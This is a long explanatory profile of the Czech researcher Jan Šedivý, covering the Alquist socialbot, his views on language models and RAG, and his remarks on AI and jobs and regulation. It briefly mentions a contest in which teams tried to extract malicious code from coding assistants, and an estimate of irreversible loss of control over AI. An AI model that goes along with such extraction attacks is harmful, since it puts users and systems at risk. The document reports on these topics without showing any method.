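# Jan Šedivý's public commentary on large language models and their risks

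## Who is Jan Šedivý, and what has the Alquist team built?

Jan Šedivý is a Czech researcher in speech recognition and conversational software. He heads a language technology group at the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC), part of the Czech Technical University in Prague. He also advises the students there who built the chatbot Alquist. English-language sources often spell his name Sedivy. He is a different person from Jiří Šedivý, who is known for his work on NATO.

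Czech television, podcasts and newspapers often ask him to explain artificial intelligence. When the CIIRC institute celebrated its tenth anniversary, the news channel ČT24 interviewed him about chatbots and their prospects, and the institute reposted the interview as *Future of the Conversational AI*. Journalists probably call him because he spent 18 years in industry, at IBM and then Google, and because his students won an international contest run by Amazon in 2021, with Stanford in second place.

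Šedivý's career began with speech recognition. According to his online CV, he went to IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center in New York State as a visiting scientist in 1992 and joined its research staff in 1994. He worked on algorithms that let personal computers, then barely fast enough for the task, recognise speech as a person talked. He was later principal designer of the version of ViaVoice, IBM's speech recognition product, for small devices such as those in cars. From 2000 to January 2008 he worked at IBM in Prague, where he founded and led a research and development laboratory. Two of his US patents, from 1998 and 2000, concern statistical language models for inflected languages such as Czech, in which words take many different endings. These models, distant ancestors of today's chatbots, estimate which word is likely to come next so that a speech recogniser can choose between candidates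 that sound alike.

Šedivý was a technical lead manager at Google from 2008 to 2010, according to *Alquist (2021)*, Amazon Science's profile of the team. Much of the work was adapting Google's products, including Maps, to the languages and countries of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He returned to the university in May 2010. His stated aims were to pass on his industrial experience and help students start companies.

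If The Org's directory of company staff is right, Šedivý also has a commercial interest in the technology that journalists ask him to explain. Its entry *Jan Sedivy* lists him as co-founder of the conversational AI firm PromethistAI since November 2019, and a second entry, *Jan Šedivý*, adds the title of Chief R&D Officer. The entry *Jakub Konrád* lists Konrád, who led the Alquist team, as another co-founder. A directory is weaker evidence than a statement from the firm or from Šedivý himself, but other sources also link the firm to his university group. CIIRC lists "Promethist" next to Alquist among the group's projects, and the team's journal article *Alquist 5.0* (2024) acknowledges help from PromethistAI linguists with Alquist's dialogues. Amazon funded the research behind the article, which declares no conflicts of interest.

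### The Alexa Prize

Alquist, named after a character in Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.*, is a socialbot, a chatbot built for open conversation on everyday topics rather than for tasks such as booking a table. For most of its history it has relied on dialogue that people scripted in advance. Designers usually draw such a script as a tree, with a branch for each reply they expect from the user. The alternative is to generate replies with a large language model, a program that can answer questions and converse because it has been trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model can respond to anything, including remarks a script doesn't cover, but it gives designers less control because nobody has read its responses beforehand.

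Amazon's university competition, the Alexa Prize, tested socialbots on the public. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (2018) describes the first round, for which Amazon chose 15 teams. Anyone with a device running the Alexa voice assistant could say "Alexa, let's chat". The system connected them to one of the bots at random and afterwards asked for a rating from one to five. A panel of judges scored the finalists.

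First place brought the winning team $500,000 in most years. The $1 million grand prize was a separate research grant to the team's university and was much harder to win. According to Amazon's *Announcing the Alexa Prize SGC3 Finalist Teams*, a socialbot had to earn a composite score of at least 4.0 out of 5 and converse coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes at least two thirds of the time. *Emory University Wins Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge* reports that no socialbot had met that standard by 2020. It also reports more than 793,000 public conversations that year, totaling 19,000 hours, which averages less than a minute and a half each.

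Alquist entered the Alexa Prize five times. Šedivý (2025) states in his slides, *ALQUIST Insight*, that the team always finished in the top three, and the results support this. In 2017 it came second to the University of Washington's Sounding Board, as Technický týdeník reported in *Studenti ČVUT si z finále The Alexa Prize v Las Vegas*. It came second again in 2018, behind Gunrock from the University of California, Davis. Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize Winner Is the University of California, Davis* gives Gunrock's average score as 3.1 and its average conversation length as just under ten minutes. In 2020 Alquist came third with 3.14, behind Stanford with 3.17 and the winner, Emory University, with 3.81, according to Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020).

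The Alquist team won in August 2021, with Stanford second and the University of Buffalo third, according to *Alexa Prize Grand Challenge 4 Awarded to Team from Czech Technical University* (2021). Alquist's average rating of 3.28 was well short of 4.0 and lower than Emory's the year before, though scores from different finals are only loosely comparable. In 2023 the team came third and won $25,000, behind the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the Stevens Institute of Technology, according to *UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards* (2023). User ratings in 2023 were lower than in earlier years, which the Alquist team attributed to expectations raised by ChatGPT, released between the two contests.

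### One remark, step by step

Konrád, Pichl and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Alquist 4.0* of how the winning version could handle a reply that its designers had not foreseen. Alquist asks a scripted question about what the user does in their free time, and the user answers, "I draw pictures."

A component called Skimmer uses a list of hand-written patterns to scan the sentence for facts worth storing. This sentence contains little to store. But if a user mentions going to the cinema with a brother, Skimmer records that the user has a brother, and the system can ask about him in a later dialogue.

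The program then tries to recognise the user's intent by finding the expected reply that the remark most resembles. The designers have written sample replies for each point in the script. The program converts the remark and the samples into lists of numbers that roughly capture their meaning, and measures how close they are. Some intents make sense only at that point in the dialogue, and the program gives these priority over intents that can come up anywhere. When it finds a good match, a simple classifier picks the exact intent and the conversation moves down that branch of the tree. When nothing is close enough, the program labels the remark "out-of-domain". The team checked this step by hand on a sample of real conversations and found that the program had caught 238 of the 273 out-of-domain remarks and wrongly flagged 15 others.

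"I draw pictures" matches nothing in the script, so a language model takes over. The team used DialoGPT, a model trained on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit. It builds a reply one piece at a time, and the probability of a whole reply T, given the conversation so far, S, is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

p(T | S) = ∏ p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here the x's are the successive pieces of text, starting with the conversation so far, and the product runs over the pieces of the reply. The team added c, a marker at the front of the input that specifies whether the reply should be a question or a statement.

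The distinction between questions and statements matters because a bot must wait for a reply after a question but can continue after a statement. In the example, the model first generates a question about what kind of pictures the user likes to draw, and the user says portraits. The model then generates a statement that portraits are hard to make, and the script resumes, with a transition that is hard to spot, at the prepared question "Do you visit galleries?"

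For every such turn, the model wrote several candidate replies, five at first and later three, and a second model picked the one people would probably like best. This had to take less than 400 milliseconds to avoid a noticeable pause. When a scripted dialogue reached its end, another component chose the next one by comparing topic labels and stored information about the user. If no suitable dialogue was left, the language model generated the reply there too.

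In a test on 100 conversations, the team's best model for generating replies to unexpected remarks gave an acceptable reply 77% of the time. The failures were mostly irrelevant or repeated what the user had already said. A few were false, and the team cites a question about whether the user knew that whales are the largest birds.

### From hand-built graphs to generated text

Alquist had a generator before the 2021 one. *Alquist* (Pichl, Matulík and colleagues, 2018) describes a small neural network in the 2017 version, trained on three million Reddit exchanges, that handled chit-chat and replied when no other part of the system could. The rest was mainly scripted, with a hand-built graph for each of ten main topics, from books to gossip. The team acknowledged that the experience was worse once a conversation left the script. The network tended to give closed, single replies, and users often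 did not know how to go on.

For 2018 the students started over. In *Alquist 2.0*, Pichl, Marek and colleagues (2020) replaced the big graphs with many short sub-dialogues. In each one, a trained network now chose the next line from those people had written, and rules blocked any line that did not follow from the previous one. A graphical editor let writers with no programming experience compose dialogues. Four people covered 27 topics in less time than five had needed for 17 the year before. In an undated post on his blog, jsedivy, Šedivý described a version with 30 topics. He gave the dialogue designer "the most important role" in making a topic entertaining, and he mentioned both generative algorithms and templates without saying how much each contributed.

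In *Alquist 3.0*, Pichl, Marek and colleagues (2020) reviewed 100 conversations with the redesigned 2018 version by hand and traced 44% of the errors to the component that judged whether the user had changed the subject. In an example the team made up, the bot asks for the user's name, the user asks why fire trucks are red, and the bot replies that it is happy to meet "Red". The 2020 version cut dialogues down to very short exchanges, such as a question and its answer, and filled in their wording from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about the world and the user. The team was experimenting with generative models by then but judged them "not yet ready for a production-level system".

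The amount of generated text seems to have shrunk after 2017 and come back in 2021 with a better model, but even then it was modest. In the hand-checked sample from 2021, the program sent 253 of 4,234 user remarks to the generator, about 6%. People had written the dialogues that made up the core of the conversation, and the language model filled gaps and wrote follow-up questions to trivia, although Šedivý's 2025 slides give 2021 as the first time the team was "relying on LLMs".

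*Conversational AI*, another set of slides (Sedivy, November 2023), puts text generation at 30%. This is not the same measurement as the 6%, but the gap is wide enough that the share clearly grew.

Behind the increase was a new generator called Barista, which Kobza, Čuhel and colleagues (2023), in *Alquist 5.0*, combined with the dialogue trees. For each remark, Barista first decides whether it needs outside information and, if so, runs a search. Two language models then work in parallel, and a set of rules picks between their replies. In 92% of cases it picked the one based on Vicuna, an openly available model. (The sources disagree about Vicuna's size. Šedivý's slides give 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the journal article mostly gives 7 billion and in one place 27 billion.)

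The journal article describes four uses of Barista's text in conversation. Barista answered unexpected remarks, as in 2021, but could now keep generating replies for several turns. It also answered questions that users asked in return. Asked for a favourite ice cream, a user might say "Vanilla. What's yours?", and the older system would have registered only "vanilla". In some new dialogues, people wrote the opening and Barista generated the rest. Barista also gave proper responses to users' opinions, which the old scripts had met with an empty "I see" or "Got it".

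Each time, control went back to the script after a set number of turns, or earlier if the user seemed bored. The team had noticed that the model was more likely to produce a nonsensical reply as it generated more replies in a row.

### Why the team kept the scripts

By 2023 the team could have dropped the trees and used a language model to generate every reply, but it gave several reasons for not doing so. In the 2021 contest the best bots had mostly used scripts, and no bot built almost entirely on a language model had won an award. Language models also had known faults. Barista was built on the chatbot BlenderBot 3 and reduced some of the weaknesses the team had found in it, but contradictions and hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) stayed at the same level. Barista was also slow, taking 2.2 seconds on average to reply with the Vicuna-based model running.

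Safety was also a concern because Amazon had strict rules on offensive content. The students had ChatGPT write 1,000 unsafe user messages and fed them to several language models. Automatic classifiers flagged a considerable proportion of the replies, although human reviewers judged about a third of those flagged to be harmless. Scripted replies rarely pose this safety problem because someone has read every line.

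The Alquist team's rivals at Stanford saw the same difficulties. *Dialogue Distillery*, the Stanford team's report on the 2023 contest, describes chatbots built purely on language models as fluent and flexible but slow, unreliable on facts and hard to control. The Stanford team also tried to bring a language model's abilities into a structured dialogue.

The Alquist team wrote that it "assumed" carefully designed dialogues would do better than a language model on common topics. Its published experiment did not test that assumption, because the ten students who took part compared versions of Barista with BlenderBot 3, and both generate their replies. The 2021 contest record offers little evidence either, since language models improved so much over the next two years. The hybrid design was a reasonable judgement about what was safe to put in front of the public in 2023, but it is not evidence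 that scripts beat language models in general, and certainly not today's models.

### The adviser and the students

Šedivý says "we" when he talks about Alquist, but his own role on the team was adviser. Amazon lists him as faculty advisor and Konrád as team leader in 2021. His name comes last on the technical reports. The 2024 article's contribution statement credits him with supervision and a share in the concept and methods, but credits the software to three of his co-authors. The 2018 dialogue manager came from a master's thesis by Petr Marek, as Šedivý noted on his blog. Marek later wrote a doctorate on combining rules with language models, and in *Dialogue Management for Conversational AI* (2023) he traces the idea to his work on Alquist.

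On the day of the 2021 win, Šedivý said in Amazon Science's *Alexa Prize faculty advisors provide insights on the competition* that it was "very beneficial for the academic team to have a challenging project".

### AlquistCoder

The group's next contest was Amazon's Nova AI Challenge of 2025, which dealt with coding assistants, language models that write code on request. Some teams built assistants and tried to make them safe, and other teams attacked them. The Prague entry, AlquistCoder, came second among the defenders. In his 2025 slides, Šedivý describes the team as second "from 90+ competitors", which makes the field sound larger than the group of defending teams it was ranked against.

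A defending team had to keep its assistant useful to honest programmers while making it hard for attackers to get malicious or insecure code out of it. Refusing every doubtful request would stop attackers but make the assistant less useful. The students had already faced a similar problem with Alquist, whose safety filter included a list of banned words and phrases. They acknowledged that the list might make the bot worse at discussing some subjects, but Amazon's rules had left them little room to balance safety against conversation quality.

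## What does he say language models can and cannot do?

Šedivý discussed ChatGPT and its use in building chatbots with Lukáš Pilka on the Czech podcast Update in early 2023, a few months after the program's release, according to CIIRC's *How the ChatGPT works*. The ČT24 interview for the institute's anniversary followed around the start of June. CIIRC listed the topics of both conversations but none of his answers. It gave equally little detail about his ČT24 comments during the February 2025 summit, in *Jan Šedivý on AI Summit in Paris*, and about a ČT24 report on large data centres the following winter. There seems to be no written account of his 2025 appearance on Czech Television's Studio 6.

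Most of the written record therefore comes from the slides he prepared for the Czech internet company Seznam in November 2023. For later years, it includes little more than one quoted sentence, a podcast title and a summary of a television appearance.

### What a model learns

In the slides, Šedivý writes that a language model learns grammar, facts, reasoning abilities and "some common-sense knowledge" from its initial training on vast amounts of text. Developers then train it on a smaller set of dialogues to hold a conversation. He says the resulting chatbot understands the intent behind a message. He probably means "understand" in an engineer's sense, closer to Alquist's matching of intents than to human comprehension.

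He spends several slides on chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. His example is a puzzle. A fifty-year-old has a daughter thirty years younger. The daughter's sister is two years older than her and twenty-five years younger than the fifty-year-old's wife. How old is the wife? The model calls the fifty-year-old's age x, so the daughter is x − 30 and her sister is x − 28. It sets x − 28 equal to the wife's age minus 25, finds the wife is x − 3, and correctly answers 47. Writing out the steps helps because each one becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so it doesn't have to produce the answer all at once.

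He relied here on published research, mainly a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, who showed models worked examples before asking a question. Writing such examples by hand is laborious, so Zhang and colleagues, whom he also cites, automated it. Their method sorts questions into groups and has the model write a sample solution for one question from each group. We can't tell from one solved puzzle how often a 2023 model would have succeeded. Developers have since trained models to work in steps without being asked, so users need the technique much less.

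Šedivý puts hallucination first in his list of "conversation problems". Most of the others were familiar from Alquist: replies that are too short, repetitive, shallow or irrelevant, contradictions, sudden changes of subject, and long delays. His main remedy, also familiar from Alquist, was to combine a language model with hand-written rules. Under these rules, the system might remind the user of the chosen topic from time to time, suggest a question about it, or lead the conversation back when the user strays. He treats all these faults as things to engineer around, and he doesn't name anything in the slides that a language model could never do.

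He also raises data and cost as constraints. He asks how much text a developer could gather from publicly available Czech sources alone, but gives no figure. He says a smaller model trained for longer will be cheaper to run in the end. The developer pays for training once but pays for every reply, and the cost of a reply rises roughly in line with the number of parameters.

The least supported claim in the slides is that people open up more easily to a "Digital Persona" than to another human. Šedivý reasons that teenagers expect their parents to judge them, partners are afraid of disappointing each other, and employees feel pressure to perform. This is plausible, but he cites no research for it, and the slide also names a wellbeing app, Elysai.

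### Hallucination and retrieval

Language models hallucinate because they build text out of probable next pieces. A true sentence that was common in the training text usually gets a high probability, but a false one can too if it resembles many true ones. For example, if someone asks where to connect the water on a particular caravan, a model that has never processed the manual can still give a fluent answer based on where caravans usually have the connection, and the prediction step doesn't check that answer against the vehicle.

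Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant documents and then has a language model answer from them. Šedivý demonstrated it in 2023 with a 400-page PDF manual for a luxury caravan, using questions such as how to connect the water pipe or control the air conditioning. The link on his slide leads to a site belonging to PromethistAI, the company he reportedly co-founded.

The program first cuts the manual into short passages. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, as Alquist did with users' remarks, and stores the lists in a database. When a question comes in, the program converts it in the same way and looks for the passages closest to it. The slides don't specify a measure of closeness, but a common one is the cosine of the angle between the list for the question, q, and the list for a passage, d:

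similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The program then gives the language model the question and the closest passages, and the model writes an answer.

Šedivý recommends RAG for facts that change over time. If the manufacturer revises the manual, someone can replace the passages in the database without retraining the model. At this stage he made the fairly modest claim that RAG supplies the model with "trusted material".

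### "Only what it really knows"

He went further in a lecture at a Seznam.cz forum, saying that RAG "answers only what it really knows", which he called great because many systems don't do this. The quote is translated from the Czech in CIIRC's *Jan Šedivý – Seznam.cz fórum*, which is undated but probably from 2024 or early 2025.

Taken literally, the remark is wrong, because there is always a closest passage, even when the manual doesn't contain the answer. A designer can have the program return no answer when nothing is close enough, but any cutoff will accept some bad matches and reject some good ones. Alquist's designers had this problem in 2021, when their program classified some unexpected remarks as scripted ones.

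A close match can also be the wrong one. If a manual covers two versions of a heater, it may have two nearly identical passages, and the program may pick the one for the other version. The document itself may be out of date. Even when the language model is given the right passage, it still predicts text using everything it learned in training, so it can fill a gap in the passage with a plausible guess. Developers usually instruct the model to answer only from the passages or reply that it can't answer, which makes guessing less common but doesn't rule it out.

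Some evidence comes from Šedivý's own group. Barista, the text generator in the 2023 Alquist, ran searches before some replies, which is a form of RAG. It still hallucinated about as often as BlenderBot 3, the chatbot it was built on. BlenderBot 3 could also search the web, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching, but it does show that a system can look things up and still make false statements. The models were weak by today's standards, so neither this result nor the one from 2021 gives an error rate for a current RAG system.

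An older method in Šedivý's 2023 slides fits his description better. For a question-answering bot for the Czech Industrial Property Office, people wrote the answers in advance, along with several ways of asking each question, such as how to register an industrial design abroad. The program finds the stored question closest to the user's and returns the prepared answer word for word, so it can't invent anything. It can still return the answer to a different question, and he notes that such a system has difficulty recognising questions outside its subject. He considered the method good for tens to hundreds of questions. RAG can cover a 400-page manual without prewritten answers, but nobody has checked the answers it gives in advance.

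A more charitable reading is that he meant a well-built RAG system will often decline to answer where a language model on its own would guess. That is an advantage, and so is being able to show the user the passage the system relied on. But a manager who took the sentence literally might not check the passage.

### A manager asks about last week

At the same forum, he showed how managers could use simple voice commands to find out what had happened in a region over the past week, and how AI could produce charts and custom analyses on the spot. CIIRC's summary doesn't explain how the system worked, but his 2023 slides describe the parts it probably used.

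Speech recognition first turns the spoken question into text. The language model then has to work out what data the question requires. One of Sedivy's examples is "How many orders did Acme, Inc. place last month?" The model translates this into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the database counts the orders. The model can then put the result into a sentence or pass it to a charting program. In another of his examples, a credit card company's customer asks when they last made a certain kind of purchase.

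For questions about totals, a database query works better than fetching passages of text because it can cover every relevant record. A RAG system normally gives the model only the few passages closest to the question. If a region had 300 incidents last week and the program fetched ten reports, the model could summarise those ten well and still give a misleading picture of the week.

The query can still be wrong, though. "Last week" might mean the past seven days or the last full week from Monday to Sunday, and a sales region might have different borders from an administrative one. If the model picks the wrong meaning, the manager gets an accurate chart of something else. The error may be harder to spot than an ordinary hallucination because nothing in the chart is invented. Showing the dates and the region on the chart would help.

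### Garden robots and jokes

In October 2025 Tomáš Poláček interviewed Šedivý on the podcast Host Reportéra. The episode's title, as given in CIIRC's *Reportér podcast*, is worded as his own statement that he looks forward to a humanoid robot that will weed his garden "in a few years", though headline writers often shorten what a guest said. The statement is a hope and a loose forecast, with no specific year, price or standard of work.

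A Czech robot shown a year later gives some idea of how much work remains. According to Czech Radio's *Lidský trup a místo nohou kola. Humanoidní robot George má nahradit lidi* (2026), George, which has a human-like torso and wheels instead of legs, first appeared in a metal body at that year's engineering fair in Brno. Its developers intend it to tend machines, sort parts and work in logistics, and expect it to be most useful in toxic or contaminated places. A garden robot has to cross soft, uneven ground and tell a weed from a seedling, whereas a factory floor is flat and its parts are known in advance. One industrial robot is thin evidence about humanoids in general, and "a few years" from 2025 have not yet passed, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

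The other forecast connected with the episode is that AI will never learn to make good jokes and will at best "come up with" an original one unintentionally. It appears in CIIRC's description of the episode, but CIIRC doesn't attribute it to Šedivý. In the next sentence CIIRC calls the episode itself funny, "even if sometimes unintentionally", so the remark about AI may be there mainly to set up that line. Šedivý may have said something similar in the interview, but his earlier statements don't settle the matter. On his blog he had credited human dialogue designers with making Alquist entertaining, which fits the forecast, but a flat "never" would be out of character given the 2023 slides. The forecast should not be counted as his without his words from the recording.

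The claim is hard to test, whoever made it. Researchers could mix jokes by a language model with jokes by professional comedians and ask people to rate them without knowing which were which. But if the model did well, a defender of the claim could still reply that it had been funny unintentionally, and audience ratings can't settle whether a program can intend anything.

### From 2023 to 2026

The latest account of his views on what AI can do comes from ČT24's economic discussion programme on 7 March 2026. According to CIIRC's summary, he said AI can do work that only people used to do, such as analysing data, writing texts and helping with programming. In 2023 he talked mostly about chatbots and how to make them converse well. The wider scope may reflect progress in the models or the change of topic, since the 2023 slides were about conversational AI and the programme was about the economy.

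His interest in letting people query their own data hardly changed from the credit card example in 2023, through the manager's voice commands, to the data analysis he mentioned in 2026. His description of RAG changed most clearly, from a source of trusted material to a method that answers only what it knows. The evidence for that change is a single quoted sentence, which he may have qualified in the lecture. CIIRC's 2026 summary doesn't mention hallucination, but it has only five short points, mostly about the economy, so the omission doesn't suggest that he thinks the problem is solved.

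## What does he say about risks, regulation, jobs and education?

Most of Šedivý's recorded views on risk and the economy come from a single television appearance. On Saturday 7 March 2026 he was a guest on *Události, komentáře z ekonomiky*, a late-evening ČT24 programme that, according to Česká televize, sums up and analyses the week's economic news. The first topic was the use of AI in warfare, and the second was whether today's economic model can withstand AI. CIIRC CTU (2026) summarised his remarks in five points, using its own wording, so some of the caution in them may be the institute's rather than his.

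He also commented on the Paris AI summit for ČT24 in February 2025, but CIIRC CTU recorded only that he appeared. He doesn't seem to have made any dated public statement on misinformation, deliberate misuse or loss of control over AI. His views on these are unknown, and he may not have been asked about them, since a guest mostly answers the interviewer's questions.

### War

None of CIIRC's five points concerns AI on the battlefield, so there is no written record of his views on, for example, AI that selects targets.

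According to Novinky.cz's *AI málem rozpoutala ozbrojený konflikt mezi USA a Čínou* (2026), the United States came close to an armed clash with China that same spring, during its war with Iran, because of an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. It later emerged that AI had helped to produce the report, which contained a serious error. The military halted the operation just before an attack.

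If the AI invented the cargo, this was a hallucination. Šedivý recommends having the model answer from trusted documents. That helps an analyst who has time to check the answer against them, but it helps much less once a report has passed through several offices and reaches a commander without the documents.

### Jobs and the economic model

CIIRC summarised Šedivý as saying that AI will significantly affect the labour market. Some professions may gradually disappear or change a great deal because AI can automate part of the work, and new kinds of jobs will emerge.

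The words "part of the work" matter here. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a program that takes over some of them doesn't necessarily remove the job. The outcome depends on how much more of the work customers want once it becomes cheaper. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the hours that each piece of work used to need, and demand for the work changes by a factor g. The hours left for people, as a fraction of the old total, are then

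(1 − s) × g

If AI cuts the time an office spends on each report by 30%, the office needs to produce about 43% more reports to keep everyone fully occupied. If demand grows by only 10%, the hours of human work fall by 23%.

The claim that some professions will disappear and others will appear is hard to get wrong, because CIIRC's summary doesn't estimate how many of either. It would be true whether total employment rose or fell by a fifth.

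The programme's second topic was on many people's minds that week. *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described how viral essays predicting disaster had just turned a distant worry about AI and jobs into an immediate one in the United States. The usual argument that the economy can't survive AI is that firms replace staff to save money, the former staff have less to spend, the firms sell less, and so they cut more staff. The usual reply is that the savings become lower prices or higher profits, and somebody spends or invests that money. The cycle is dangerous if spending falls faster than the savings are spent or invested, which could happen if most of the gains go to a few people who spend little of them. CIIRC recorded no direct answer from Šedivý to the question, only his forecast that jobs will change.

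The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, surveyed 750 executives and found that finance chiefs expected AI to eliminate about half a million American jobs in 2026. *AI Productivity Paradox Persists, and CFOs Eye 0.5M Layoffs* (2026), a Best Practice AI business briefing that summarised the survey, gives a figure of 55,000 for 2025. The 2026 figure, which is a forecast by managers rather than a count of lost jobs, is about nine times as high but still less than 0.5% of the American workforce.

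Fortune (2026) reported that the IT services firm Cognizant planned to hire about 25,000 junior workers in 2026, a fifth more than the year before, because AI gives inexperienced staff access to expertise. IBM was tripling its entry-level jobs for young people. Both companies sell AI services, so they have a reason to promote good news about AI and jobs. Fortune also mentioned a record gap between corporate profits and workers' pay, which better fits a more pessimistic view of AI's effect on workers.

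The survey and the hiring plans don't strictly contradict each other, because some firms can recruit while the economy as a whole loses jobs. Together they support Šedivý's claim that work is changing, but they don't yet support calling the change "significant" if that means mass unemployment. Both are American, and the Czech labour market may behave differently.

The Czech fiscal council, Národní rozpočtová rada, has made the optimistic case about jobs on its blog. It argues that when machines and better fertilisers let far fewer people grow far more food, workers moved into industry, health care, education and occupations that earlier generations could not have imagined. Anyone who counted only the existing jobs would have predicted a catastrophe, it says. The council adds that this history is no comfort to people whose qualifications are losing value. It wants policy to help people retrain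 and start firms rather than protect every existing job regardless of the consequences.

The comparison with farming has a weak point. A tractor could replace a farmhand but couldn't do other work, such as accounting, that the farmhand's children could take up. Šedivý's own examples of what AI can now do are data analysis, writing and programming, which are the sort of work people have retrained for in recent decades. New jobs will protect employment only if AI can't soon do them too, or if customers prefer a human. He may have a reason to expect this, but CIIRC's summary doesn't include one.

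### Learning to adapt

According to CIIRC, Šedivý says companies and employees must learn new skills and work with modern technology or risk becoming less competitive. If one firm can do the same work for less, its rivals have to follow or lose customers.

How quickly they have to follow is less clear. More than half the firms in the survey had invested in AI, but their executives perceived larger productivity gains than anyone had measured. Best Practice AI also cites a Goldman Sachs finding that AI added nothing to American economic growth in 2025, despite $410 billion in spending. A company that waited out 2025 may not have lost much. However, the finding is weak evidence about what a company would lose by waiting now, because it covers a single year, firms often need several years to reorganise their work around a new technology, and the models have improved a lot since then.

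Šedivý reportedly co-founded a firm that sells conversational AI, so he has something to gain if companies take the advice. That is relevant to judging the advice but doesn't make it wrong.

The summary doesn't specify which skills employees should learn. Šedivý seems to have made no public statement about how schools should handle AI, so the summary is also the closest thing on record to a view on education policy. The rector of his university, Michal Pěchouček, has been more specific. Pěchouček, an AI researcher and former technology director of the antivirus company Avast, told Vohlidal (2026) in an interview for Czech Television in April that AI makes sense in every phase of a scientist's work. He expects scientists to write their papers with it, but he wants people to keep deciding which problems need solving.

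By November, Pěchouček was discussing AI's risks. In Český rozhlas' *Matematika je pod brutálním útokem AI* (2026), he expects AI to help check assignments that another AI wrote, which he calls a little dystopian. The university is trying to work out how to stop AI tools from pushing young scientists towards superficial work and depriving them of deep understanding.

Šedivý's advice also faces a difficulty, because people can learn to operate an AI tool quickly, but judging its output takes knowledge they normally acquire by doing the work themselves. A manager who gets a chart by voice command, as in his demonstration, needs to know roughly what the data should look like to notice that the chart covers the wrong week. A worker who had learned only how to ask the tool for a chart would work faster but be less able to spot the mistake.

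### Europe's lag

According to CIIRC's summary, Šedivý said Europe lags behind the United States and China in AI because those countries invest far more and have strong technology companies to drive development.

The investment figures support what he said about the United States. Best Practice AI reports a forecast of $6.7 trillion in data centre investment worldwide by 2030, with $2.7 trillion, or about 40%, in the United States. AI startups took about $52 billion, or 41%, of the $128 billion in venture capital invested in 2025. The leaders were Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, all American. These figures don't test what he said about China. Because they measure investment, they also don't show how far behind Europe's models are in capability.

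The Czech response so far is much smaller. CIIRC CTU reports in *Vladimír Mařík speaks on Události ČT about Czech AI Factory* that a consortium led by VŠB – Technical University of Ostrava won a European contract worth more than a billion crowns to build the Czech AI Factory. At roughly 21 crowns to the dollar, a billion crowns is a little under $50 million. The $410 billion spent on AI in 2025 is more than 8,000 times as much.

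Judging the factory by that ratio would be unfair, because one contract is only part of a country's effort and the project has a different purpose. It will provide a supercomputer and services to research, industry, smaller firms and the public sector. This could help Czech companies adapt, as Šedivý wants, but it will hardly close the gap with the largest American developers. His institute has a significant part in the project, so his employer benefits when governments decide Europe should spend more.

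Europe may not need to match American spending in every area. *prg.ai newsletter #58* describes a Czech-led European project to build a language model that works as well in smaller languages, such as Estonian or Lithuanian, as in German. Companies that sell worldwide have less reason to focus on smaller languages, although their models often handle them well.

Other Czech researchers also see a lag. Tomáš Mikolov, a pioneer of neural language models who works at the same institute, gave an interview in early 2024. The host summarized his position as being that AI is not a threat and that Europe and Czechia are "tragically lagging behind", and CIIRC reposted the summary. Pěchouček agrees about the lag, but he said in a May interview for the magazine *Hrot* (Goldbergerová, 2026) that excessive regulation is not the main reason for it.

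In CIIRC's summary of his remarks, Šedivý doesn't blame regulation either. Loosening the rules would help Europe quickly if they were the main obstacle. But if the obstacle is a shortage of capital and large technology companies, lighter rules might make Europe more attractive to investors without by themselves producing a European company able to spend tens of billions a year.

### Regulation and security

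CIIRC says only that Šedivý considers regulation, security and ethics issues that society will have to address. He seems not to have commented publicly on the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation of AI, or on Czech AI policy.

The AI Act sets duties according to the risk of each use. Šedová (2025) explains in *Partial effectiveness of the new Artificial Intelligence (EU) Act* that it bans systems that threaten fundamental rights and places strict requirements on high-risk uses, for example in health care or justice. Providers of large models have had safety and transparency duties since 2 August 2025. A duty to label AI-generated content followed in August 2026, and TV Nova (2026) reported that it also covers the media. Legislators were amending the Act before all of it applied.

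The European Commission expected most AI systems to pose little or no risk (*Umělá inteligence*, 2023). Much of what Šedivý has demonstrated probably falls into that category. An assistant that answers questions from a caravan manual could hardly threaten anyone's rights. A hospital that used the same method to help decide on treatment could face much stricter duties, because the AI Act's requirements depend more on how a system is used than on its technique. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't address the first topic of his March broadcast.

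The Act applies directly in Czechia, but *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Czech telecommunications regulator (ČTÚ), explains that each country needs its own law to set up supervision and penalties. ČTÚ's leaflet *AI Act v ČR* promises a minimal Czech law with no extra bureaucracy and acknowledges that the public and businesses strongly dislike new regulation.

Radim Polčák, a vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, is more critical of the Act. In an e15 interview, *Na nástup umělé inteligence nejsme připraveni, říká prorektor Masarykovy univerzity Polčák* (July 2026), he argues that it took effect too early. He still sees an advantage in European regulation, because large technology companies would ignore a purely Czech law. He expects them to adapt to the European rules, though with many exceptions.

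Šedivý's team has practical experience with security through AlquistCoder, where it had to balance blocking abuse against allowing legitimate work. Regulators face a similar trade-off. Saying in general terms that security needs attention doesn't settle how much to restrict, and people who agree that rules are needed usually disagree about this.

Pěchouček's university news service, CTU (2026), quoted him in May as saying that research on AI ethics and safety exists but that its impact doesn't match the speed of AI's development. In July he said that AI had begun to carry out cyberattacks, which he had long warned about.

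### Romportl and Pěchouček

Jan Romportl, another Czech AI expert, worries about much larger dangers than those in CIIRC's summary. He discussed them in Impuls' *Pokud vznikne psychopatická AI, jsme v loji všichni* (2026), after a talk at a festival in Ostrava in September 2026. He cited people at the AI company Anthropic who put the chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the next decade at about 10%, and said that such estimates had long circulated in the field. The figure is their judgement, as there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

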